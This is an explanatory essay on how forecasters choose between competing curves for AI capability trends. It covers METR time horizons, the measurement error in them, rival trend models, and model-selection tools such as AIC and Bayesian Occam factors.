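# Choosing between competing explanations of AI capability trends when forecasting

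## What is being forecast, and what is a mechanistic story?

Forecasters who extrapolate trends in artificial intelligence (AI) usually score a series of AI systems, plot the scores against the systems' release dates, fit a curve and extend it a few years ahead. Investors, policymakers and AI developers rely on such forecasts, and many developers have promised to tie their safety measures to what their systems can do. But the record is short, and several quite different curves fit it about equally well and then diverge after it ends. Choosing between them depends partly on statistics, partly on what causes AI progress, and partly on an old question in the philosophy of science, whether a simpler theory deserves more trust.

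### Turning capability into a number

The usual way to score an AI is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Within a few years, the best systems go from failing almost all of a benchmark's problems to passing almost all of them, and the score can then no longer separate a good system from a better one. Tracking a trend over many years therefore requires a measure that covers a wider range of ability.

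In 2025, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, proposed measuring an AI by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which the AI succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a 50% time horizon of about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

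No task sits exactly at the halfway point, so METR gets the horizon from a fitted curve. For each AI it assumes that the chance of success $p$ falls as the human time $t$ rises, in this way:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, and the slope $\beta$ sets how sharply success drops off on longer tasks. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, which is what "50% horizon" means.

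For an imaginary AI with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, the formula becomes $p = 1/(1 + t/60)$. The AI has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50% chance for a one-hour task and a 20% chance for a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. With a slope of 2, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes and the 50% horizon would still be an hour. A slope of about 1 is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

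The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an AI can work on its own. AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

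The horizon is also specific to a set of tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues found that AIs did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Single horizons are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The longest horizons are the least reliable, because long tasks are expensive to time. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the task set it introduced in January 2026, and had estimated the others. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated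 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the AIs were weaker at work that called for judgement than at coding.

The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one general scale. The research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, works out which benchmarks are harder by comparing AIs that have scores on several of them. The index has no unit, and its values are meaningful only relative to one another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record at 174 in November 2026, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

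### Why the scale is logarithmic

GPT-2 has a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 has one of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. On a one-metre-tall chart with a linear scale and o3 at the top, GPT-2 would sit a third of a millimetre above the floor, and the early years of the record would be invisible. A logarithmic scale keeps them visible by giving every doubling the same height, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two.

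A straight line on such a chart means exponential growth, that is, growth with a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted one,

$$\ln h = a + b \times \text{release date},$$

and the doubling time follows from the slope as $\ln 2 / b$. They got 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, which works out at a factor of about 3.4 a year. (The pace has since picked up; Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives 3.6 months from METR's November update.) A line that bends upwards on this chart means superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A line that bends over and goes flat is the later part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling.

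The logarithmic scale also explains why forecasters can trust the trend more than any point on it. If METR's human times were all twice too long, every horizon would be off by the same factor, and correcting them would lower the line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this kind of error in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks. That bias would distort the trend more, because the error would grow with task length and change the slope.

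METR does not use release dates to compute time horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so the method doesn't force the points into a straight line. But equal distances on the chart's vertical axis need not be equal steps in difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated task difficulty from the AIs' own results, it hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some bends in the trend line could therefore come from using task length as the scale.

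### Curves, trend models and stories

The word "model" is confusing here because it can mean an AI system or a statistical formula. Nguyen and Fithian sensibly use it only for formulas and call the systems AIs.

A single curve gives one number for every date, whether or not that number is correct. An example is "The horizon was 110 minutes in April 2025 and doubles every 207 days."

A trend model is a family of curves that share a formula. For example, $y = a + bt$, where $y$ is the logarithm of the time horizon and $t$ is time, describes every straight line on the chart. It gives no forecast until $a$ and $b$ are estimated from data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight such families, including the hyperbolic model $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$, which goes to infinity at the date $t_0$.

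A mechanistic story is a claim about causes that is meant to explain the shape of the curve. An example is "The horizon doubles at a steady rate because developers increase their computing power at a steady rate." This story favours the straight-line family, but it also implies that the line should bend if growth in computing power slows. No formula in $t$ contains that implication, which is why stories are attractive to forecasters. Their weakness is that several stories can fit the same formula. A recent upward bend could come from a new training method or from AIs that help to build their successors, and those two causes imply very different things about 2030.

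Six stories are in play:

- Inputs grow steadily: developers add computing power, data and research effort at a roughly constant exponential rate, and capability rises in step.
- Training AIs to reason gave a one-time gain: reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for right answers, sped progress up for a while, and the old pace returns once that training takes a sizable share of computing power, which the essay *METR Time Horizons* expects in 2026 or 2027.
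- S-curves overlap: each method improves fast and then levels off, but a new one takes over in time, and the sum looks like one smooth exponential.
- Longer tasks become relatively easier: the skills that carry an AI from one-week to two-week tasks are fewer than those that carried it from one minute to two, so doublings come faster and faster.
- AI speeds up AI research: better AIs help to build better AIs sooner, a loop on which there is suggestive but indecisive evidence in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).
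- A ceiling is coming: money, power, data or the method itself runs out, and the curve flattens.

Some of the stories can be true together. Kwa and colleagues expected the automation of research to push the trend up and limits on computing power to hold it back, possibly at the same time.

### Fit, overfitting and extrapolation

A parameter is a number in a formula that we estimate from the data, like $a$ and $b$ in the straight line. Fit is how closely the resulting curve matches the data. The usual measure of fit for a trend line is the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points, and the best-fitting line has the smallest sum.

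The usual measure of fit for passes and fails is likelihood, the probability that the formula, with given parameter values, assigns to the observed results. Suppose an AI passes a 15-minute task and fails a four-hour one, and the two attempts are independent. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, the pass and the failure each have a probability of 0.8, so the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. With a horizon of 15 minutes and the same slope, it is 0.5 × 0.94, or 0.47. These two results therefore favour the 60-minute horizon. METR chooses the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that maximise the likelihood of all the results, after reducing the weight of large groups of similar tasks.

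The same toy case shows how a good fit can mislead. Raising the slope to 5 while keeping the 60-minute horizon increases the likelihood to 0.998, which is almost perfect. But the curve now gives the AI a 97% chance of success on any 30-minute task, based on only two attempts. This is overfitting, which means the parameters have adapted to accidents of a small sample and will probably predict new results poorly.

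The remedy is to test a formula out of sample, on data that was not used to fit it. METR did so for its own success curves. It left out one group of related tasks at a time, fitted each AI's curve to its other results, and scored the predictions for the missing group. Of about a dozen formulas, one that gave all AIs the same slope predicted best. Giving each AI its own slope can only improve the fit to the data used for fitting, but it made the predictions worse. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 26 AIs, for which the common slope cuts the number of parameters from 52 to 27.

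Fitting a separate flexible curve to each AI had not helped METR, but Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions from one flexible curve shared by all the AIs than from the plain formula. Extra parameters helped where there was enough pooled data to estimate them.

All these tests stayed inside the range of the data, because the missing tasks were similar in kind and length to the ones that remained. AI forecasters mostly have to extrapolate, which means predicting outside that range. Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029. The best horizon they had measured was 110 minutes, and their longest task took about 30 hours. They calculated an 80% interval about two years wide from noise in the data, but warned that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether it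 held for real work at all.

A forecaster can judge models by fit, simplicity, causal plausibility and success in predicting new data, and these criteria can favour different models. One example is the choice between the straight line $y = a + bt$ and the quadratic $y = a + bt + ct^2$, both fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon. The quadratic always fits at least as well, because it becomes the straight line when $c$ is zero. The line is simpler, with one parameter fewer. Forecasters may disagree about causal plausibility, since anyone who thinks AI is already speeding up AI research has a reason to expect $c$ above zero, while anyone who expects a ceiling has a reason to expect $c$ below zero. Success in predicting new data might favour a third model, with one straight line for AIs that developers trained to reason and another for the rest. A forecaster who has to name a date must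 therefore choose among models that can all fit the existing data closely.

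## How far apart can forecasts be when the fits are equally good?

Trend models that fit METR's results about equally well have given dates years apart for the same milestone, and one of them gives almost no chance of reaching it at all. The most direct comparison is *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026. It fitted four trend models to METR's task results up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and extended each one to 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. The longer horizon is far beyond anything METR can measure, but it matters because the forecasting group AI Futures Project has associated it with an AI that could take over coding.

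### Four curves through the same results

METR first estimates a horizon for each AI and then draws a line through the horizons. The reanalysis estimated everything in one step with an item response model, a tool that examiners have used since the 1960s to compare pupils on questions of unequal difficulty. In its standard form, the chance that AI $i$ passes task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

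where $\theta_i$ is the AI's ability and $b_j$ is the task's difficulty. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. An AI whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes it half the time.

In the statistical model, a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, plus a random amount for each task. The random amounts were large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than the average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. METR's own formula instead assigns the same difficulty to all tasks of the same length.

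Ability, in turn, depends on the release date, again with a random deviation for each AI. The four trend models differ in the shape of this relationship, which can be a straight line (two parameters), a quadratic (three), a power law that can bend either way (three) or an S-curve with a ceiling (four). Ability and the logarithm of human time share a scale, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. Under the straight-line model, the horizon's estimated doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

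The four models scored almost the same. On ELPD-LOO, a measure of how well a model predicts single results left out of the fit (not later ones), they were within about 6 points of each other. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the outcome, was 0.067 for all four. The dates were not almost the same:

| Trend model | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
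|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Without the saturating model, the central dates span ten months for a one-month horizon and 31 months for a 125-year horizon. Each interval assumes that the model in its row is right. A forecaster who picked the straight line and reported a range of June 2031 to October 2033 would have missed the quadratic's central date by a year and a half. Even if the model in a row is right, its intervals are too narrow, because the reanalysis treated the human times as exactly known.

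In a fifth model, ability becomes infinite at a finite date, the singularity. Bayesian fitting starts from a prior, a range of plausible values for each parameter, and updates it with the data to produce a posterior. For the singularity date, the posterior hardly differed from the prior. METR's results gave almost no evidence for or against any particular date, so a singularity date quoted from such a fit mainly reflects the prior.

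The data did contain some information about the shape of the trend. The fitted power law bent upwards, so under that model the data didn't support slower-than-exponential growth. This is consistent with the saturating model's good score, since an S-curve also bends upwards before it flattens. The results didn't show what comes after the upward bend.

A METR researcher objected in the comments that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the more exotic shapes would probably fit those early years badly. The reanalysis then added the older AIs, which brought the scores closer together, to within about 3 points. All four smooth curves fit poorly around a visible kink in the longer record. Korenblit, a data science student who built on the reanalysis, instead fitted a broken line, which broke in early 2024 and was more than seven times as steep afterward. When Korenblit weighted the broken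 and straight lines to best predict held-out data, the broken line got 64% of the weight. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win".

### The same number of parameters, and infinity by 2030

Models that fit equally well can give different forecasts even when they are equally complex. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal showed this in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Most of the critique concerns the structure of the forecasting model behind the scenario, but part of it examines a single curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

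The formula for such a curve follows from a geometric series. Let the first doubling take a time $T_0$, and let each later doubling take a fraction $\alpha$ less than its predecessor. The doublings last $T_0$, $T_0(1-\alpha)$, $T_0(1-\alpha)^2$ and so on, so the time needed for $n$ of them is

$$t = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of doublings by time $t$:

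$$n = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha t/T_0)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The horizon after $n$ doublings is $H_0 2^n$, where $H_0$ is the starting horizon. Therefore

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The exponent is negative because $\ln(1-\alpha)$ is negative, so the horizon goes to infinity as $t$ approaches $T_0/\alpha$ and the bracket shrinks to zero. The lengths of the doublings add up to $T_0/\alpha$, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

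The time until the horizon becomes infinite, $T_0/\alpha$, does not depend on the starting horizon. With the scenario's central values, a first doubling of 4.5 months and $\alpha$ of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether AIs start at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. A Reddit user tried something close to this on the full simulation, replacing the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved out to 2035. The formula breaks down for dates after the horizon becomes infinite, and when titotal entered the year 2030, it returned a complex number.

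That alone does not disqualify the curve. It could be a decent approximation for a few years, and the scenario's forecasters did switch to another method above a certain horizon. But titotal found that the data don't favour it over other superexponential curves. Fitted to METR's 11 data points for the 80% horizon, the shrinking-doubling curve has a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 0.3855 years and an $\alpha$ of 8.38%. Its horizon reaches infinity after 4.6 years, by 2030. A curve that is quadratic on the logarithmic chart fits about as well and also has three parameters, so counting parameters cannot decide between them. It gives a horizon of a few months at the same date.

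titotal then drew six curves, each with a story to justify it, and noted when each would reach two thresholds. The *AI 2027* forecasters Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland had taken an 80% horizon of 1.5 months and of 10 years respectively as the mark of a superhuman coder.

| Story | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
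| The fast pace of 2024–2025 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Progress accelerates slowly (the quadratic) | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Recent methods run out, and the curve hits a ceiling | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. They are also not equally good fits in the strict sense, because some of the stories come with a reason to discard the early data. The "new normal" story ignores everything before the recent speed-up, for example. The 2026 reanalysis is the cleaner comparison, since there every trend model had to account for the same results. Still, forecasters do argue about which data points belong to the current trend, and that freedom widens the range of dates further.

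### Why the curves agree about the past

A sigmoid begins as an exponential. If the horizon has a ceiling $K$, a growth rate $r$ and a midpoint $t_m$, then

$$H(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_m)}}.$$

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so $H$ is close to $Ke^{r(t-t_m)}$, which is plain exponential growth. The sigmoid is lower than that exponential by the fraction $H/K$. The gap is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling, which is too small to notice in METR's data, and grows to 50% at the inflection point, where the sigmoid reaches half the ceiling.

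Early data therefore tell us almost nothing about the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling, say from 100 hours to 200, and moving the midpoint one doubling time later would leave the early part of the curve practically unchanged. titotal ran into this when fitting a logistic curve, the sigmoid above, to scores on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. The fit put the ceiling barely above the current scores, which titotal did not believe. The *AI 2027* forecasters had avoided the problem by choosing the ceiling themselves. *Position* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's data, with the inflection point already in the past, and the same problem is a reason for care with that fit.

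More generally, any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough span. Near a given moment, the logarithm of the horizon is approximately $y_0 + y_1t + \tfrac{1}{2}y_2t^2$. The last term is the bend, and it grows with the square of time, so halving the length of the record cuts the bend to a quarter. For example, on a shrinking-doubling curve with $T_0$ of 4 months and an $\alpha$ of 8%, the horizon grows almost sixtyfold from one year before the starting date to one year after. Yet a straight line on the logarithmic chart, with a constant doubling time of 4.1 months, stays within about 13% of the curve throughout.

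Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with a mechanism they understand much better. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, took the standard model of an epidemic, which divides people into susceptible, infected and removed, and added a lockdown. People enter confinement at a rate $q$ and leave it at a rate $p$. If each case initially infects $R_0$ others, that number eventually falls to

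$$R_0\,\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

Infections peak and decline if the reproduction number falls below 1. If it stays above 1, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again at a lower rate, until too few people are left to infect. The infection curve bends downwards in both cases, so the bend doesn't prove that a peak is coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spain's active cases in March 2020. It matched the data well, but its 95% forecast interval ranged from the epidemic flattening to growing exponentially. Only 26% of the futures compatible with the data contained a peak. Spain reached a peak around 18 April, but that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, after the last data point.

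Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated noiseless case data from their own equations, with a lockdown too weak to stop the spread, and fitted the model to the growth phase. The forecasts still diverged, and 3% of them had the epidemic under control. Some of that divergence presumably arose because the fitting method allowed for noise that wasn't there. The uncertainty was greatest near the threshold between control and continued spread, and adding more days of data did not always reduce it.

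They also warned about fitting growth curves such as the logistic, because these always level off, so a forecaster who uses one cannot discover that growth is slowing without leveling off. Fitting a sigmoid to AI data likewise assumes that a ceiling exists, and the fit can only estimate where it would be. AI forecasters are arguably worse off than epidemiologists, who at least know that an epidemic cannot infect more people than the population contains.

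### How precise is a time horizon?

How soon new data can distinguish between the curves depends on how precisely METR can measure a horizon. METR reported in March 2026 that the biggest source of error is the choice of tasks. There were only about 230, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and a different selection could easily have halved or doubled an AI's horizon.

The best AIs have the widest intervals because their time horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading AIs at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*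 argues that METR's chart shows a trend over several years but cannot distinguish AIs of plainly different ability released closer together, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart.

A leading AI's estimated horizon also depends on its results on very short tasks. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical AI is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. The fitted success curve assigns near-certain success to very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make it slope more gently. A gentler slope moves the 50% point to longer task lengths, where there are few tasks to constrain it.

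Other reasonable choices moved the same AI's horizon by similar amounts, mostly downwards. Using only the tasks that METR had kept private cut it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that it had not trained on the public tasks. Different formulas for the success curve lowered the horizons of recent AIs by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler found in November 2026 that horizons rise by 28–47% if one accounts for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its average human times.

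Estimates of horizons at 80% success are even less certain. The reanalysis distinguished an AI's chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from its chance on a random task of that length. At this level of success, the second is lower because unusually hard tasks reduce it more than unusually easy ones raise it. Using the second gave 80% horizons roughly ten times shorter. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had also used the chance on a random task in his own model, but got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. His best guess at the reason for the difference was that the reanalysis had mixed tasks that people had completed under timed conditions with tasks whose length METR had only estimated.

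Even so, the choice of definition affects the dates less than the shape of the curve does. Switching from one definition to the other delays the 125-year horizon at 80% success by 20 months in the linear model and 10 months in the quadratic model. Switching from the quadratic to the linear model delays it by 34 months under the definition for average tasks.

Errors that grow with task length can distort the trend, and METR found a likely example. Its measurements of how long tasks take humans are noisy. 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without a successful attempt fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which makes the AIs that can do them look more capable than they are.

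To estimate how much noise in the times affects the horizons, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to no noise. The horizons of AIs before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR stressed that the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. If 36% is about right, the newest point on the chart is too high by a factor of nearly 1.6 and the older ones are not, which would make a straight trend appear to bend upwards.

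ErnestScribbler's robustness check is only partly reassuring. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14% and hardly changed the doubling time. But the doubling time measures the line's average slope, which is mostly similar across competing trend models. The models differ in how the trend bends, and estimates of the bend are much more sensitive to an error in the last few points.

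### How long until the curves separate?

Suppose the horizon doubles in the next 4 months. In one possible future every later doubling also takes 4 months, and in the other each takes 8% less time than the one before, so that the horizon would become infinite after 50 months. The formula above gives the growth in each case:

| Months from now | Constant doublings | Shrinking doublings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
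| 6 | × 2.8 | × 2.9 | 1.02 |
| 12 | × 8 | × 9.8 | 1.2 |
| 18 | × 23 | × 41 | 1.8 |
| 24 | × 64 | × 230 | 3.6 |
| 36 | × 512 | × 39,000 | 77 |

After a year the two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.2, but METR's error bars are often a factor of two in each direction, so a measurement of one new AI could not show which is right. The gap reaches a factor of two after about 19 months, when a measurement exactly on one curve would begin to exclude the other. A measurement halfway between the curves would exclude neither until the gap reached a factor of four, after about 25 months. METR's suspected overestimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is as large as the gap after 16 months.

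Several AIs give better evidence than one. Independent errors average out, and because all the AIs attempt the same tasks, they share part of the error, which cancels when one compares their horizons. But the calculation assumes that everyone knows the present doubling time exactly. In practice, a forecaster refits each trend model as results come in, and a straight line can tilt a little to follow a curve that is bending away from it. Two years seems a fair guess for how long it would take to tell these particular futures apart, and it would take longer with a smaller $\alpha$.

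By that time the horizon would have grown at least 64-fold, from 12 hours to at least 768, which is more than four months of full-time work. No task in the set that METR was using in March 2026 was longer than 30 hours. METR's November update added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America, but Kinniment and colleagues, who wrote the update, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

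## Why should a simpler model predict better?

If it takes two years of new results to tell the curves apart, a forecaster who needs a date now has to choose between them on other grounds. The traditional one is parsimony, which favors the model with fewer adjustable parameters when two models fit about equally well. AI progress may not be simple, so it is not obvious why this rule should make forecasts more accurate.

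### What is wrong with a perfect fit?

Any 15 points with different dates lie exactly on some polynomial with 15 coefficients. A forecaster could therefore fit the horizons of 15 AIs with no error, but the curve would typically swing up and down between the points and rise or fall steeply after the last one. A straight line would miss nearly every point but give a more believable forecast. Philosophers call the choice between such curves the curve-fitting problem. *The Curve Fitting Problem* (Bandyopadhyay, Boik and Basu, 1996) reports the philosopher Clark Glymour's 1980 conclusion that no satisfactory rationale for curve fitting was available.

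The damage is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the true trend is a straight line on the logarithmic chart, and every measured horizon misses it by an independent, normally distributed error. A forecaster fits several polynomials to 15 AIs and then tests them on 15 new AIs with the same release dates. These are the expected sums of squared errors, in units that make the variance of a single error 1:

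| Curve | Coefficients | Error on the old AIs | Error on the new AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 13 | 17 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 12 | 18 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Polynomial through every point | 15 | 0 | 30 |

The true line has an expected error of 15 on either set. Each fitted coefficient lowers the expected error on the old AIs by 1 and raises it on the new ones by 1. The polynomial through every point has 15 coefficients, so its expected error on the new AIs is 30, twice the unavoidable 15, even though they have the same release dates as the old ones.

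### Akaike's theorem

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* that statisticians already had the rationale Glymour was missing. They relied on a 1973 theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which generalises the pattern in the table.

Forster and Sober define the predictive accuracy of a family of curves, such as all straight lines, as the average score that its best-fitting member would get on fresh data from the same source. The score is the member's log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability it gives to the fresh data) divided by the number of data points. The average is taken over endless repetitions, each with one new data set for fitting and another for scoring. Nobody can do this with the history of AI, which happened only once, but Akaike's theorem shows how to estimate the average from a single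 data set.

The proof compares the fitted curve with the best member of the family, meaning the one that would predict new data best on average. In the table's example that is the true line. Nobody knows which member is best, but the comparison still works:

1. On the old data, the fitted curve has at least as high a likelihood as the best member, because the forecaster chose it for exactly that. Some of its advantage comes from following accidents of the sample. With $k$ adjustable parameters, the advantage in log-likelihood averages $k/2$.
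2. On new data the accidents are different, so following the old ones is now a source of error. The fitted curve does worse than the best member, again by $k/2$ on average. The two amounts are equal because both depend on how far noise has pushed the estimated parameters away from their best values.
3. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the fit to new data by $k/2 + k/2 = k$ on average.

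If $L$ is the likelihood of the best-fitting member and $n$ the number of data points, subtracting the overstatement gives

$$\text{estimated predictive accuracy} = \frac{\ln L - k}{n}.$$

The table is consistent with this. The straight line's squared error is 4 units higher on the new AIs than on the old ones. With an error variance of 1, log-likelihood falls by half a unit for each unit of squared error, so the line's log-likelihood on the old AIs overstates its log-likelihood on the new ones by 2, which is the number of coefficients.

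So a simpler model predicts better only when its rival's extra parameters add more error than they remove, and a real bend in the trend can easily be large enough to make an extra parameter worthwhile. Let $B$ be the sum of squared gaps between the true trend and the straight line closest to it, in the same units as before. If the true trend is a quadratic, the straight line's expected error on new AIs rises from 17 to $17 + B$, and the quadratic's stays at 18. The quadratic therefore predicts better when $B$ is above 1. On the old AIs, switching from the line to the quadratic is expected to reduce the error by $1 + B$, so the two models predict new AIs equally well when the expected reduction is 2. This argument doesn't assume that nature is simple. It also implies that a false model can predict better than a true one. If $B$ is 0.5, the trend really is bending, but the straight line still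 predicts better on average.

The theorem has conditions that AI forecasters should take seriously. The new data must come from the same source as the old, with the same spread of release dates, so the theorem doesn't cover a forecast for 2030. The errors must be independent, or the likelihood must account for their dependence. The family of models must contain the truth or come close to it. The likelihood must be roughly a normal curve around its peak, which usually takes plenty of data. *Bayes is guaranteed to overfit* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the same reservation about "well-behaved problems" and adds that a Bayesian's single best estimate also overfits on average.

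Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem is only about averages, so noise can make the overstatement in any one data set larger or smaller than $k$.

### AIC and its correction for small samples

Multiplying the estimate by $-2n$ gives the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2k,$$

for which lower values are better. What it estimates, up to a constant that is the same for every candidate, is how far a fitted model will be from the process that produced the data. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-probability that one gives up by predicting with the model instead of the truth. AIC is only comparative, so the winner among several bad models can still be bad.

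With few data points AIC is too lenient. *An investigation into in‐sample and out‐of‐sample model selection for nonstationary autoregressive models* notes that it tends to choose overcomplicated models in small samples. The usual remedy is the corrected version,

$$\text{AIC}_c = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1},$$

which has the same target. The extra term vanishes as $n$ grows and explodes as $k$ approaches $n$. A common rule of thumb, which *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* follows for records of at most 50 points, is to use the correction whenever there are fewer than 40 data points per parameter. Fifteen AIs and a four-parameter model make fewer than four.

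### The Bayesian penalty for flexibility

Bayesians have another way of arriving at a penalty for complexity. They ask how probable each model is, given the data. By Bayes' theorem, this is proportional to the model's prior probability (how plausible it was beforehand) times the probability of the data under the model. *Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) calls the second factor the evidence for the model and shows why it tends to be lower for flexible models.

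Suppose that one model allows ten possible data sets and gives each a probability of 1/10. A more flexible model allows 100, including those ten, and gives each a probability of 1/100. If one of the ten turns up, the evidence favours the restrictive model by ten to one. If one of the other 90 turns up, the restrictive model is ruled out. Each model's probabilities have to add up to 1, so a model that allows almost any outcome gains little support from fitting the one that occurred.

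For a model with one parameter, MacKay's approximation is

$$\text{evidence} \approx L \times \frac{\text{range of the parameter after the data}}{\text{range of the parameter before the data}}.$$

The fraction is called the Occam factor, after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher associated with the preference for simple theories. If a forecaster thought the bend in the trend could take any value in a range 2 units wide, and the data narrow that range to 0.4 units, the Occam factor is 1/5. The quadratic then has to make the data five times as likely as the straight line does for the two models to be equally well supported. If the forecaster had started with a range of 20 units, the quadratic would have to make the data 50 times as likely. A forecaster with no idea how strongly the trend might bend therefore needs much more evidence for a bend than one who expected roughly the right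 amount.

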